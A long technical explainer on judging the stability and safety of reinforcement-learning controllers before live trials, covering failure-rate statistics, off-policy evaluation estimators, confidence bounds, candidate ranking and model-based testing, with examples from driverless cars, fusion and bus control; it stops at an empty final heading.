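# Checking reinforcement-learning controllers for stability and safety before live trials

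## What has to be shown, and why live trials cannot show it alone

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to control something by trial and error, using a numerical score as guidance. Engineers have trained controllers this way for walking robots, power systems and fusion machines. Before such a controller is allowed to run real hardware, treat a patient or drive on a road with people on it, someone has to judge whether it will be stable and safe, usually with few live trials or none. They have to rely instead on logged data, fitted models, simulators, repeated training and mathematical proof.

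### Policy, loop and reward

Researchers call the trained function a policy; control engineers call the same thing a feedback controller. It takes the latest measurements and returns an action, such as a motor voltage, a drug dose or a steering angle. The plant, which is the engineers' word for the real system, responds. Sensors measure the result, the policy returns the next action, and so on round. This circle is the closed loop. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial on joining machine learning with control theory, write it in essence as two lines:

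uₖ = π(xₖ)

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

Here xₖ is the state of the plant at step k, uₖ the action, π the policy, f the plant's dynamics and wₖ a disturbance such as a gust of wind. In practice nobody knows f exactly, and often it is entirely unknown.

The designer also writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each state and action. The return is the sum of the rewards over one run, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. The standard teaching example is a cart on a short track with a pole hinged on top. The controller pushes the cart left, pushes it right or leaves it alone. In the version that Schoellig and colleagues use, the reward is the product of three factors. It is 1 when the pole is upright and still with the cart in mid-track, and zero when the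 pole hangs straight down.

Training adjusts the policy's parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. The algorithm repeatedly runs the policy, compares its actions with the rewards that followed, and shifts the parameters towards the actions that did well. The experience can come from a simulator, the plant itself or old logs. Learning from old logs is called offline reinforcement learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026) defines it as learning from a fixed set of trajectories that an unknown behaviour policy collected. The behaviour policy is whatever chose the actions in the log, which may be an older controller, a human operator or some mixture.

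Logs record only the situations that the old controller met, a problem that recurs throughout the subject. Suppose the old controller never let the pole lean more than five degrees. The log then has no record of what happens at fifteen, and the new policy may well reach that angle. This difference between the situations in the data and those that the policy meets when it runs is called distribution shift. Ordinary training does not protect against its consequences. Schoellig and colleagues write that the model-free methods best suited to control, which learn without a model of the plant, need an extremely large amount of data and offer no safety guarantee.

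### Four claims that need different evidence

"The controller works" can mean at least four things, and good evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

The weakest claim is that the average return is high enough. A few hundred runs are usually enough to check this, since the uncertainty of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. But the average can be high despite a rare disaster. If 999 runs return 100 points each and the thousandth wrecks the machine and returns zero, the mean is still 99.9.

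A second claim is that the new policy beats the present controller. The evaluator needs figures for both under matching conditions, and a bad policy can still pass if the present controller is worse. In the largest example, Waymo (2026), which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, over more than 220 million miles. Waymo's data page gives rates of 0.01 such crashes per million miles for its cars and 0.23 for human drivers, or roughly three crashes where human drivers would have had about fifty. A gap that wide is hard to put down to chance. However, this is the company's own analysis, and although it adjusts the human figure for where in each city the cars drive, it cannot fully adjust for the time of day. Quartz (2026) also relays the caveat that the cars keep to pre-mapped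 urban roads. The results can fairly be read as showing that the cars are better than human drivers on these streets, but not that they are safe on any road.

Stability has a narrower meaning in control engineering than in everyday speech. It is a property of an equilibrium, a state in which the system stays if nothing disturbs it. A pendulum has one equilibrium hanging straight down and another balanced straight up. The hanging equilibrium is stable because a nudge makes the pendulum swing in a small arc, and a smaller nudge gives a smaller arc. It is also asymptotically stable because friction then brings the pendulum back to rest. The upright equilibrium is unstable because a nudge makes the pendulum fall. A balancing controller must make the upright position asymptotically stable in the closed loop.

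Formally, with no disturbance acting, an equilibrium x̄ is stable if some continuous, strictly increasing function g with g(0) = 0 satisfies

‖xₖ − x̄‖ ≤ g(‖x₀ − x̄‖)

for every step k and for every starting state x₀ within some distance r of x̄. For asymptotic stability the bound must also shrink to zero as k grows. The words "every step" and "every starting state" matter here. A single run in which the pole falls can refute the claim, but no finite number of successful runs establishes it, which is why engineers reach for tools such as Lyapunov functions, energy-like quantities that fall at each step. Nor does a high return stand in for stability. In the cart-pole example, a pole that leans twenty degrees, momentarily at rest in mid-track, still earns 0.97 out of 1, so a policy could rock back and forth indefinitely and score well.

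The last claim is that the probability of a harmful event is below a stated limit. To make this claim testable, someone must specify the event, the limit and the unit of exposure (per run, per mile, per patient). A controller can be stable and still cause harm, for example by bringing the pole upright every time but slamming the cart into the end of the track on the way. It can also fail to bring the pole upright without causing harm, by leaving the cart parked and the pole hanging, though this earns no reward. A record of no breaches so far is not enough to show safety, as Schoellig and colleagues point out, because some states are within the limits but make a later breach unavoidable. For example, a car travelling at 100 km/h ten metres from a wall has not hit anything yet, but it cannot stop in time.

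### How many live runs it would take

Counting outcomes in live trials is enough to estimate average return, and often to compare controllers, but measuring the rate of a rare harm this way takes far more trials.

If runs are independent and each has a probability p of failure, the chance of n runs in a row without failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. An evaluator who wants 95% confidence rules out every p that would make n clean runs less than 5% likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the evaluator can say only that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in a thousand takes 3,000 clean runs, and showing that it is below one in a million takes three million.

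All three million runs must be free of failures, because a single failure raises the bound to about 1.6 in a million. A controller with a true failure rate of one in two million, half the allowed rate, would complete three million runs without a failure only about 22% of the time. To pass reliably, a controller has to be far better than the limit, or the test has to be far longer.

What would such numbers cost?

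- **Vehicles.** Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that a driverless fleet does no worse takes 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles and about 96 deaths.
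- **Medicine.** The planners of *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, thought 1,250 patients feasible in two years. Had none of them suffered liver trouble, the bound would still have been 2.4 cases per 1,000. A learned dosing policy would face the same sum.
- **Fusion.** Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, call direct testing on the machine "prohibitively expensive", and they report one live shot of their controller on the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego.
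- **Robots.** These look cheap by comparison. In a pole-balancing example from Schoellig and colleagues, one evaluation of a controller setting uses 30 seconds of data. Three million runs of that length, with no pause to reset the pole, take almost three years, and the hardware wears all the while.

Waymo's cars had covered 220.6 million driverless miles by March 2026 and were adding more than 4 million a week, so 275 million miles is no longer an unrealistic total. But the company drove those miles after deployment, with passengers aboard, so they could not have been the evidence for deploying the cars. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that test-driving alone cannot show safety in advance still holds.

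Even these totals are a best case, because the rule of three assumes, among other things, that trials are independent, and real trials may not be. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* included children who received the varnish several times, so it recalculated its bound for several degrees of correlation between treatments of the same child. The same problem arises when a controller is run ten times from each of thirty starting positions. If the outcome depends only on the starting position, the 300 runs provide only as much information as thirty, and the bound is about 10% instead of 1%.

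Another assumption is that somebody would have noticed a failure. When a drug trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers followed, and for how long. The same questions apply to controller trials, because a ten-second run cannot reveal a drift that takes a minute to appear.

The third assumption is that nothing changes between testing and use, including the software, roads and weather. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a thread on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor concedes the engineer Phil Koopman's objection that such assumptions are normally wrong. The contributor still thinks the calculation is worth doing, because a claim that fails even under ideal assumptions is plainly overoptimistic. This seems right, and it makes the rule of three more useful for rejecting claims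 than for supporting them.

### Evidence that needs no live trial

The same contributor and colleagues have reworked the RAND problem to ask how much failure-free driving adds to what one could claim beforehand. This question is more useful because live runs no longer have to supply all the evidence. The rest has to come from other sources, each of which requires its own assumptions.

| Source of evidence | What the evaluator does | What has to hold |
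|---|---|---|
| Logged data | Estimates the new policy's return from runs that another policy produced | The log covers the actions that the new policy would take, and it records whatever influenced the old choices |
| Fitted models | Trains models of the plant on the logs and runs the policy inside them | The models stay accurate in the states that the new policy reaches |
| Simulators | Runs the policy in a program built largely from known physics | The simulator matches the plant in the respects that matter for the claim |
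| Repeated training | Trains the policy several times from different random seeds and compares the results | A flaw shows up as disagreement; copies that share data and a simulator can also share a mistake |
| Proof | Derives stability or safety from equations for the closed loop | The real plant lies within the stated model and its error bounds |

Every row depends on a description of the plant, whether a log, a fitted model, a program or a set of equations. These descriptions are never exact, and the hope is that small errors in them do little harm.

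### Why small errors grow in a loop

That hope can fail badly in a closed loop, because each error feeds into the next step. In a simple case, a model of the plant makes a new error ε at every step, and the dynamics multiply any existing error by a factor a. The total error e then follows eₖ₊₁ = a·eₖ + ε, and after n steps from a correct start it equals ε(aⁿ − 1)/(a − 1). If the model adds one millimetre of error per step, the total grows to about 1.2 metres in fifty steps when a = 1.1, but never exceeds one centimetre when a = 0.9.

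So the damage depends on the plant as much as on the model. *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models* (2022) found that, in simulation, the error soon levelled off in simple stable systems but varied a good deal in size and shape across robot tasks. Policies that copy an expert have the same problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes problems in which a policy with a small error on the expert's data makes exponentially larger errors once it runs in closed loop.

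Distribution shift makes this worse. Evaluators usually score a model or policy on held-out data, a part of the log not used for training, but the behaviour policy produced that part too. If a careful driver made the log, every held-out example has the car near the middle of its lane. The held-out score therefore does not measure what happens when a learned policy steers slightly wrong and drifts towards the edge, where it has no examples to go by and its next error is likely to be larger.

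A model with low prediction error can still lead to poor control, because the controller needs the model to be right about what changes when the action changes. If the operator hardly touched the steering while a log was recorded, a model could predict that log almost perfectly and still have the effect of steering backwards. *Data-Efficient Model Learning for Control with Jacobian-Regularized Dynamic-Mode Decomposition* (2022) reports a milder case, in which two models of a four-rotor drone were compared over 100 test trajectories. The first model, fitted to 8 training trajectories, had a prediction error of around 1.5 in 74% of the tests, compared with 25% for the second, fitted to 24. Yet the drone tracked its path better with the first model, probably because that model was right about how the next state responds to small changes in state and action.

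Prediction error can still be useful to an evaluator. In *Indirect data-driven predictive control and the state-space predictor* (2026), a comparison over 10,000 randomised runs, the most accurate predictor also gave the best closed-loop control. Engineers can also avoid some of the compounding of errors by fitting a separate predictor for each future step instead of feeding one model its own output, according to *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control* (2026).

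The 10,000-run comparison also varied the source of the data. Some came from open-loop runs, in which the actions do not depend on the state, and some from closed-loop runs, which have a controller in the loop. Predictors fitted to open-loop data led to more control failures. Every predictor, including those fitted to open-loop data, scored better on closed-loop test data than on open-loop test data. The same model can therefore look good or mediocre depending on the test data, and its held-out error means little unless the evaluator knows which policy produced that data.

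## Estimating a new controller's performance from logged data

Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's return from runs of another policy. The data come from the real plant rather than a model, but the old policy chose all the actions, so the evaluator has to infer from their results what the new policy's actions would have led to.

### What the log must contain

The log must record the state xₖ, the action uₖ and the reward rₖ at every step k. Several estimators also need b(uₖ|xₖ), the probability with which the behaviour policy b chose that action. Many organisations cannot supply it. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu, Norouzi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a behaviour policy that mixes machine learning with hard-coded business rules. The evaluator then has to fit a model that imitates the old controller and take the probabilities from that model. The estimators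 multiply these probabilities along a run, so small errors compound. If each probability is 5% too low, the product after fifty steps is too low by a factor of 13.

The old controller must also have tried the actions that the new one would take. This is the coverage condition. In every state x that the new policy π can reach,

π(u|x) > 0 implies b(u|x) > 0

If the old controller always braked at a yellow light, the log contains no evidence about driving on. Voloshin, Le and colleagues note in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that evaluators often cannot verify that the old controller had some chance of taking every action the new one might take. Even when this condition holds, an action that the old controller took once in a million runs leaves almost no data. In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Steier describes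 a coefficient that measures how well the data cover the states the new controller visits. A larger coefficient means worse coverage, so more data are needed. If it is infinite, more data of the same kind will not help without further assumptions.

### Reweighting the logged runs

Importance sampling counts each logged run more or less heavily, according to how much likelier the new policy was to produce it than the old one. Each step has a ratio ρₖ = π(uₖ|xₖ)/b(uₖ|xₖ), and the weight W of a run is the product of its ratios. With G for the return of a run, the estimate is

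V̂ = average over the logged runs of W·G

This calculation needs no model of the plant. The probability of a run is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability of the action and the probability of the plant's response. The starting state and the plant's responses have the same probabilities under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio, leaving only the action probabilities. If there is coverage and the action probabilities are correct, the estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many logs.

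The importance-sampling estimate from any single log can be far off. Suppose the old controller picks actions A and B half the time each, whatever the state, and the new controller picks A 90% of the time. The ratio of the new probability to the old is 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B, so its expected square is 0.5 × 1.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 1.64 per step. A run's weight is the product of its per-step ratios, and the expected square of that weight is about 141 after 10 steps and 5.5 × 10¹⁰ after 50. Dividing the number of logged runs by the expected squared weight gives a rough effective sample size, the number of live runs that would be about as informative. By this measure, 1,000 logged runs of 10 steps are about as informative as 7 live runs. For runs of 50 steps, it would take about 55 billion logged runs to provide as much information as one live run.

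The runs that matter are hardly present in the log:

| Times A was chosen in ten steps | Share of logged runs | Share of the new controller's runs | Weight W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 34.9% | 357 |
| 9 | 1.0% | 38.7% | 39.7 |
| 8 | 4.4% | 19.4% | 4.4 |
| 7 or fewer | 94.5% | 7.0% | 0.49 or less |

Almost three quarters of the new controller's runs contain at most one B, but only about eleven in 1,000 logged runs do. The estimate depends on those eleven, and most of all on whether the log includes a run of ten As. The log has a 38% chance of including none.

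Per-decision importance sampling removes some of this noise. A later action cannot affect an earlier reward, so each reward needs only the ratios up to its own step. With Wₖ = ρ₀ρ₁…ρₖ and discount factor γ, the estimate becomes

V̂ = average over the logged runs of Σₖ γᵏ Wₖ rₖ

This is still unbiased. In the example, the expected squared weight falls from 141 to 1.64 for the first reward but stays at 141 for the tenth.

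Weighted importance sampling instead divides by the total weight:

V̂ = Σ W·G / Σ W, with both sums over the logged runs

The weighted estimate cannot fall outside the range of the logged returns, but it is biased. With a single logged run, the weight cancels and the estimate for the new controller is just the old controller's return on that run. The bias shrinks as runs accumulate, and Voloshin and colleagues found the weighted estimates generally more accurate than the unbiased ones. Combining weighting with per-decision ratios tended to work best.

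Reweighting logged runs requires the new controller to pick its actions with some randomness. Many trained controllers are deterministic and have continuous actions, so they always output the same exact voltage or steering angle in a given state. An old controller with some random variation will almost never have chosen exactly that value, so nearly every logged run gets a weight of zero. If the old controller was also deterministic, the log contains only one action for each state, and reweighting cannot work wherever the two controllers differ.

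Fu and colleagues worked around the problem by adding artificial noise to the new policy's actions. But wide noise changes the controller being evaluated, and narrowing it makes the weights huge again. Suppose both controllers aim at the same voltage, the old one's actions are normally distributed around it, and the noise added to the new one has a tenth of that spread. The expected squared weight is then about 7.1 per step and 3 × 10⁸ after ten steps, even though the two controllers take the same action on average.

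### Learning values from single steps

Fitted Q evaluation avoids multiplying ratios. It estimates the Q-function Q(x,u), the expected return from taking action u in state x and following the new policy from then on. The evaluator starts with Q = 0 everywhere. For each logged step, which led from x and u to a reward r and a next state x′, the evaluator computes the target

r + γ·Q(x′, π(x′))

where π(x′) is the action that the new policy would take next, or an average over its actions if it is random. A regression, usually a neural network, then learns to predict these targets from x and u, and the fitted function becomes the Q for the next round. After one round Q covers one step of reward, after two rounds two steps, and so on. Once it settles, its average over the starting states, with the new policy's first action, is the estimate. The method needs no action probabilities from the old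 controller, and it accepts deterministic policies.

How much this saves depends on the plant. *Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the large-sample variance for problems with a finite number of states and actions. In that variance, each step's noise is multiplied by the square of a single ratio, which compares how often the two policies visit that state and action at that step. If the actions in the example above don't affect later states, and the reward is equally noisy after A and B, the expected squared ratio stays at 1.64 however long the run is. 1,000 logged runs then give about the same precision as 610 live runs analysed in the same way. If the state instead includes a record of every past action, the ratio equals the full product again and the saving disappears.

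Fitted Q evaluation has lower noise but introduces bias. Each regression target uses the estimated Q-value at the next state for the action the new policy would take there. If the log has no similar action near that state, the regression extrapolates, and the error enters the next round's targets. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) explains that standard guarantees also require the regression to be able to represent the targets produced by any function it might have fitted in the previous round. Being able to represent the true Q-function is not enough. Without the stronger condition, the rounds can become unstable because the regression minimises error over the old policy's data, while errors spread along the new policy's path.

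Doubly robust estimators combine a fitted Q̂ with importance weights. With V̂(x) for the average of Q̂(x,u) over the new policy's actions, each logged run contributes

V̂(x₀) + Σₖ γᵏ Wₖ [rₖ + γV̂(xₖ₊₁) − Q̂(xₖ,uₖ)]

The first term is the fitted prediction. The bracket is the difference between how the logged step turned out and what was predicted, and the weights adjust these differences to the new policy. If Q̂ is exact, the differences average zero and the weights introduce no bias. If the action probabilities are exact, the corrections cancel the errors in Q̂ on average. The estimate is therefore right on average when either Q̂ or the action probabilities are exact, which gives the method its name. If both are somewhat wrong, the estimate can be biased. In a plant with random responses, the differences are never all zero, so large weights still amplify them.

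Marginalised estimators also replace the product of ratios with a single one. They ask what share of its discounted time the new policy would spend at each state and action, compared with the share in the data. With w(x,u) for that ratio,

V = 1/(1 − γ) × average over the logged steps of w(x,u)·r

The ratio w is not known in advance, but the share of time it implies at any point must equal the share that starts there plus the share that arrives from elsewhere. One family of methods looks for the ratio that violates this rule least across a set of test functions, but these methods can miss errors if the set is too small. Van der Laan and Kallus instead fit the ratio through repeated rounds of ordinary supervised learning. They prove that this converges if the chosen class of functions can represent the true ratio and the data cover the new policy's path.

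When the logged data don't cover every state and action the new policy would reach, one fallback is to count only the reward it would earn before first reaching an uncovered state and action. If rewards are never negative, this gives a lower bound on the policy's performance. If crashes carry large penalties, the bound can fail because a crash may occur in the part left out. Adding a constant to make every reward non-negative restores the bound, but this amounts to assuming the worst possible reward at every step of the uncovered part.

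### Lower bounds and intervals

A point estimate from a thousand runs worth seven is no basis for a live trial without some measure of its error. Wang and colleagues trace the early work on this to Thomas and co-authors (2015), who combined importance sampling with concentration inequalities, formulas that bound how far an average can stray from its true mean. The simplest of these, Hoeffding's inequality, shows the difficulty. If the weighted return W·G always lies between 0 and B, then with probability 1 − δ the true value is at least

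V̂ − B·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

after n runs. In the ten-step example with returns between 0 and 1, B is 357. For 95% confidence and 1,000 runs the margin is about 14, so the guarantee is useless for a return that cannot exceed 1. Shrinking the margin to 0.1 takes 19 million runs. Capping the largest weighted returns helps, because a cap can only lower the average of a non-negative quantity, so a lower bound on the capped average is still valid. Even so, Wang and colleagues describe bounds of this type as often overly conservative, and they normally require the behaviour policy's probabilities.

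Bootstrap intervals are narrower but have weaker guarantees. The evaluator draws a new log of the same size from the old one, with replacement, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results estimates the uncertainty. According to Wang and colleagues, some researchers resampled individual steps, but later experiments showed that this can produce inaccurate error estimates because steps within a run depend on each other. Resampling whole runs avoids this problem but requires complete runs, which many logs lack.

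Their 2026 method estimates the plant's transition probabilities from all the data, including fragments of runs, and uses them to simulate new runs. In their simulations, it gave tighter intervals and more accurate variances in most settings. The theory covers only problems with finitely many states and actions, and holds only in the limit of large logs, so it does not directly apply to a robot arm controlled by a neural network.

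Resampling cannot add data that the log lacks. In the ten-step example, 38% of logs contain no run of ten As, and an interval computed from such a log leaves out a third of what the new controller would do.

Hidden confounders are a worse problem, because more data only narrows the interval around a wrong estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) sets out the conditions for treating an estimate from logged data as the effect of deploying the new policy. One is that the records include whatever influenced both the old choices and the outcomes. Records of human decisions often fail this condition. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, but the log does not record which half. Doctors give a drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. The drug raises survival from 50% to 60% in severe cases and from 90% to 95% in mild ones. In the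 log, 63.5% of treated patients survive and 86% of untreated ones, so a policy that treats nobody looks far better than one that treats everybody. In fact, 70% of all patients would survive if nobody were treated, and 77.5% if everybody were.

Like the rule of three, the intervals assume that nothing has changed since the runs. If a bearing has worn since then, the true value can lie well outside a correctly computed interval.

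### Ranking candidates

An evaluator often has many trained controllers, say twenty, and must choose a few for live trials. An estimator that overstates every controller's return by 100 points gives wrong predictions of their performance but can still rank them correctly.

Researchers score rankings in two ways. Spearman's rank correlation compares the estimated order with the true one, and runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Regret at k measures what the evaluator loses by trying only the k candidates with the highest estimates. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) uses a normalised version:

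regret@k = (V_max − V_top k)/(V_max − V_min)

V_max and V_min are the true returns of the best and worst candidates, and V_top k is the true return of the best among the k chosen. If the true returns range from 0 to 100 and the evaluator's first pick has a return of 95, regret at 1 is 0.05. If the best candidate is the second pick, regret at 2 is zero.

The ranking can also include the old controller, which helps show whether a new one would beat it. But if all the candidates are dangerous, even an accurate ranking will put a dangerous one first. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that judging the cost and danger of deployment may still require an absolute estimate of performance.

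### How well the estimators have done

Voloshin and colleagues tested 33 methods in eight simulated environments, running the new policy 10,000 times in each case to find its true value. No method was consistently best. The most successful, a hybrid of fitted Q evaluation and doubly robust estimation, came within 10% of the best performer in 30% of the conditions, compared with 23.7% for plain fitted Q evaluation. In a racing game with runs of 1,000 steps, none of the methods that estimate values directly clearly beat the crude guess that the new policy would match the old one's average performance.

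They also questioned the common belief that long runs are the main difficulty. Starting from short runs and similar policies, they either lengthened the runs or made the policies differ more. They matched the two changes in difficulty, measured by the largest single-step ratio raised to the power of the number of steps. Longer runs increased the error tenfold, while greater differences between the policies increased it a hundredfold. This is a reason for developers to keep each new controller close to the one that produced the log.

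The benchmark by Fu and colleagues concentrates on harder control tasks, from balancing a pole to controlling a simulated humanoid or a robotic hand. Each task comes with a fixed log and 10 to 96 candidate policies, whose true values come from at least 1,000 simulated runs each. Half of the benchmark is deliberately favourable, because the logs come from policies in training and have good coverage, and the candidates learned from those same logs. In the other half, the logs come from sources such as random actions or human operators, and the candidates did not learn from them, so they visit different states. Some of the hand tasks include only 5,000 to 11,000 logged steps of human demonstration, compared with 3 million steps for the humanoid. The baselines range from importance sampling and fitted Q evaluation to fitted models of the plant, and the benchmark scores them on absolute error,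 regret and rank correlation.

Paine and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, studied how to choose among policies trained on the same log with different settings. They ranked the policies by a score computed from the log, then compared this ranking with the policies' actual returns. For two training methods that keep a policy close to the behaviour policy, value estimates fitted separately from training had a rank correlation above 0.9 with actual returns on most tasks. Policies from a third method, which strays further from the log, were much harder to rank, especially on the locomotion tasks. Even there, the policy chosen by the estimate usually outperformed the one with the median return. The separately fitted estimates also ranked policies better than the values produced during training.

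Estimators built on a fitted model of the plant are now rated more highly than when Voloshin and colleagues found that they could be among the worst of the direct methods. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) treats a model-based method from 2024 as the state of the art on the benchmark of Fu and colleagues.

### Choosing among estimators without knowing the answer

Every estimator has its own settings, such as network size, and changing them can produce very different estimates. Zhang and Jiang (2021) call this a "chicken-and-egg situation" in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, because the evaluator needs a tuned estimator to tune the policy but has no true value to tune the estimator against.

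When the plant responds randomly, the candidate Q-function with the smallest average squared difference between Q(x,u) and the target r + γQ(x′,π(x′)) on held-out steps may not be the best one. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) shows that the squared difference includes the randomness of the target, which is smaller if a candidate's values for good and bad next states are too close together.

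Suppose a run starts in one state and moves with equal chance to a good state, which then pays 10, or a bad state, which pays nothing. Without discounting, the true values are 5 for the start state, 10 for the good state and 0 for the bad state. The error at each step is the difference between a state's value and the reward plus the next state's value. The true values are always off by 5 at the first step and exact at the second, for a total squared error of 25. Wrong values of 6, 8 and 3 have an average squared error of 6.5 at each step, for a total of 13, so minimizing squared error would favor them over the true values.

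Bellman tournaments get round this by averaging the errors with their signs before judging their size. For the true Q-function, the positive and negative errors cancel in every state. In the version that Liu and co-authors proposed in 2025, the evaluator multiplies candidate i's errors by the values of each candidate j in turn, averages over the held-out steps, and keeps the largest result in absolute size. The candidate with the smallest such maximum wins:

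minᵢ maxⱼ | average of Qⱼ(x,u) × [Qᵢ(x,u) − r − γQᵢ(x′,π(x′))] |

In the small case, the true candidate scores zero against both sets of values. The wrong candidate's average errors are +0.5 at the start, −2 in the good state and +3 in the bad state. Multiplying these errors by the true values and adding the results gives −7.5 per run, so the wrong candidate scores worse.

Liu and co-authors' guarantees weaken when the candidate estimators are nearly alike, which they tend to be when they differ only in a few settings. To address this, van der Laan and colleagues multiply the errors by differences between candidates and subtract a penalty for the size of each difference. Their method was often more accurate than the earlier tournament on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and about as good on the benchmark of Fu and colleagues. Their guarantees are relative to the best candidate in the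 pool, so if every candidate is bad, the method will still select a bad one.

### Choosing a bus controller from its critic values

*From Observation to Intervention* (Shen, Bi and colleagues, 2026) applies selection from logs to bus bunching. A late bus finds more passengers waiting and falls further behind, while the bus behind it catches up, until the two run together. A controller can prevent this by holding buses briefly at stops. The logs cover only uncontrolled buses and contain no holds, so the study treats an unusually slow trip between two stops as if it were a hold.

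Shen and colleagues trained policies on the same log with many settings. Each run also produced a critic, a network that predicts return, and they scored each policy by its critic's average value at the end of training. They then ran every policy for 100 simulated morning peaks. The critics underestimated the returns throughout, probably because the logs came mostly from poorly spaced buses, but the rank correlation between critic value and actual return was still 0.67.

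The policies fell into two clusters, one that had learned something useful and one that had not, and critic values separated them well. That separation may account for most of the correlation. If a score separated two equal-sized groups perfectly but ranked policies randomly within each, its rank correlation would still be about 0.75. The critic values are therefore good evidence for discarding failed policies but much weaker evidence for choosing between two that work.

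The five policies with the highest critic values show this. The standard deviation of the gaps between buses was 125, 111, 117, 98 and 113 seconds under these policies, compared with 96 seconds under the best policy of all. An operator who tried all five would have found one almost as good as the best. Trying only the top-ranked policy would have given the least regular service of the five, although that policy also held buses for the shortest time.

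Both the logs and the test runs came from a simulator fitted to GPS records of a bus route in Chengdu, so the result doesn't show how well the ranking would hold if real conditions differed from the logs. Policies trained on logs from a rule-based holding controller did worse than policies trained on logs from uncontrolled buses, and worse than the rule itself. Shen and colleagues suggest that the rule's logs covered a narrower range of situations and actions.

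### Checks to run on an estimate

The effective sample size is the quickest check for any estimator that uses weights. From the log itself, it is

(Σ W)² / Σ W²

with both sums over the runs. If it comes to 7 for a log of 1,000 runs, the evaluator should trust the estimate about as far as an average of seven live runs. The same holds for claims about rare harm: as a rough guide, seven clean live runs rule out only failure rates above 35%.

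A low effective sample size is a stronger sign of trouble than a high one is of reliability. In the ten-step example, a log with no run of ten As has an effective sample size of about 26, which is higher than that of a log with such a run, even though the log without one is more misleading. The average weight reveals the problem, because it should be close to 1 but is about 0.65 in a log with no such run.

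Overlap needs a separate check, particularly for fitted Q evaluation, which produces a precise-looking number whether or not the log supports it. If there are only a few possible actions, the evaluator can count how often the old controller took the new one's preferred action in each region of the state space. If actions are continuous, the evaluator can instead measure the distance from each action the new controller proposes to the nearest logged action in a similar state. Checking only the logged states is not enough, because the new controller may leave them after a few steps. The cut-off method of van der Laan and Kallus estimates how much of the new controller's discounted time passes before it first leaves the covered region. When coverage is poor, Steier recommends reporting an interval instead of a single figure and delaying deployment until more data arrive.

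The evaluator also knows, at least approximately, the old controller's average return. Running the procedure with the old controller in place of the new one should reproduce that value. This tests fitted Q evaluation and marginalised ratios, but not plain importance sampling, where every weight is then 1 and the estimate is automatically right. If the estimate does not match, something is wrong with the regression, the discounting or the data. A match is weaker evidence, because the test does not cover actions outside the log.

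If the log covers two past controllers, the evaluator can run a harder test by estimating the second controller's return using only the first one's runs, then comparing the estimate with the return the second actually achieved. This exposes errors from poor coverage and can also expose a hidden confounder or a change in the plant between the two periods. The test is most informative when the two past controllers differ about as much as the new controller differs from the old one.

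## Testing a controller in models fitted to past data

The evaluator can also use the log to fit a dynamics model, which predicts the plant's next state from its present state and the action, and then run the new policy in that model. Like fitted Q evaluation, this method does not need action probabilities and works for deterministic policies. It also produces whole runs, so the evaluator can see whether the state settles or drifts. However, the model has to extrapolate whenever the new policy does something that the log does not contain.

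### Fitting a model and running it

Most of these models predict a distribution instead of a single next state. A neural network takes the state x and the action u and returns a mean μ(x,u) and a standard deviation σ(x,u) for each state variable. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the logged transitions as likely as possible. If the errors are normally distributed, this means minimising

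Σₖ [ (xₖ₊₁ − μ(xₖ,uₖ))² / (2σ(xₖ,uₖ)²) + ln σ(xₖ,uₖ) ]

Errors cost less where σ is large, and the logarithm keeps the network from making σ large everywhere.

To test a policy, the evaluator takes a starting state from the log and then alternates between policy and model:

uₖ = π(x̂ₖ)

x̂ₖ₊₁ = μ(x̂ₖ,uₖ) + σ(x̂ₖ,uₖ)·zₖ

Here zₖ is a fresh draw from the standard normal distribution. The first state comes from the plant, and the model computes each later state from its own output, so its errors can compound. The estimate is the average return over many such runs.

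Training algorithms can limit how much model errors compound by starting from a logged state and running the model for only a few steps. Char, Abbate and colleagues (2023) point out in *Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Control* that one well-known method, MOPO, uses runs of one or five steps. An evaluator cannot use such short runs, because a claim about return or stability concerns the whole run.

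### Noise in the plant and gaps in the data

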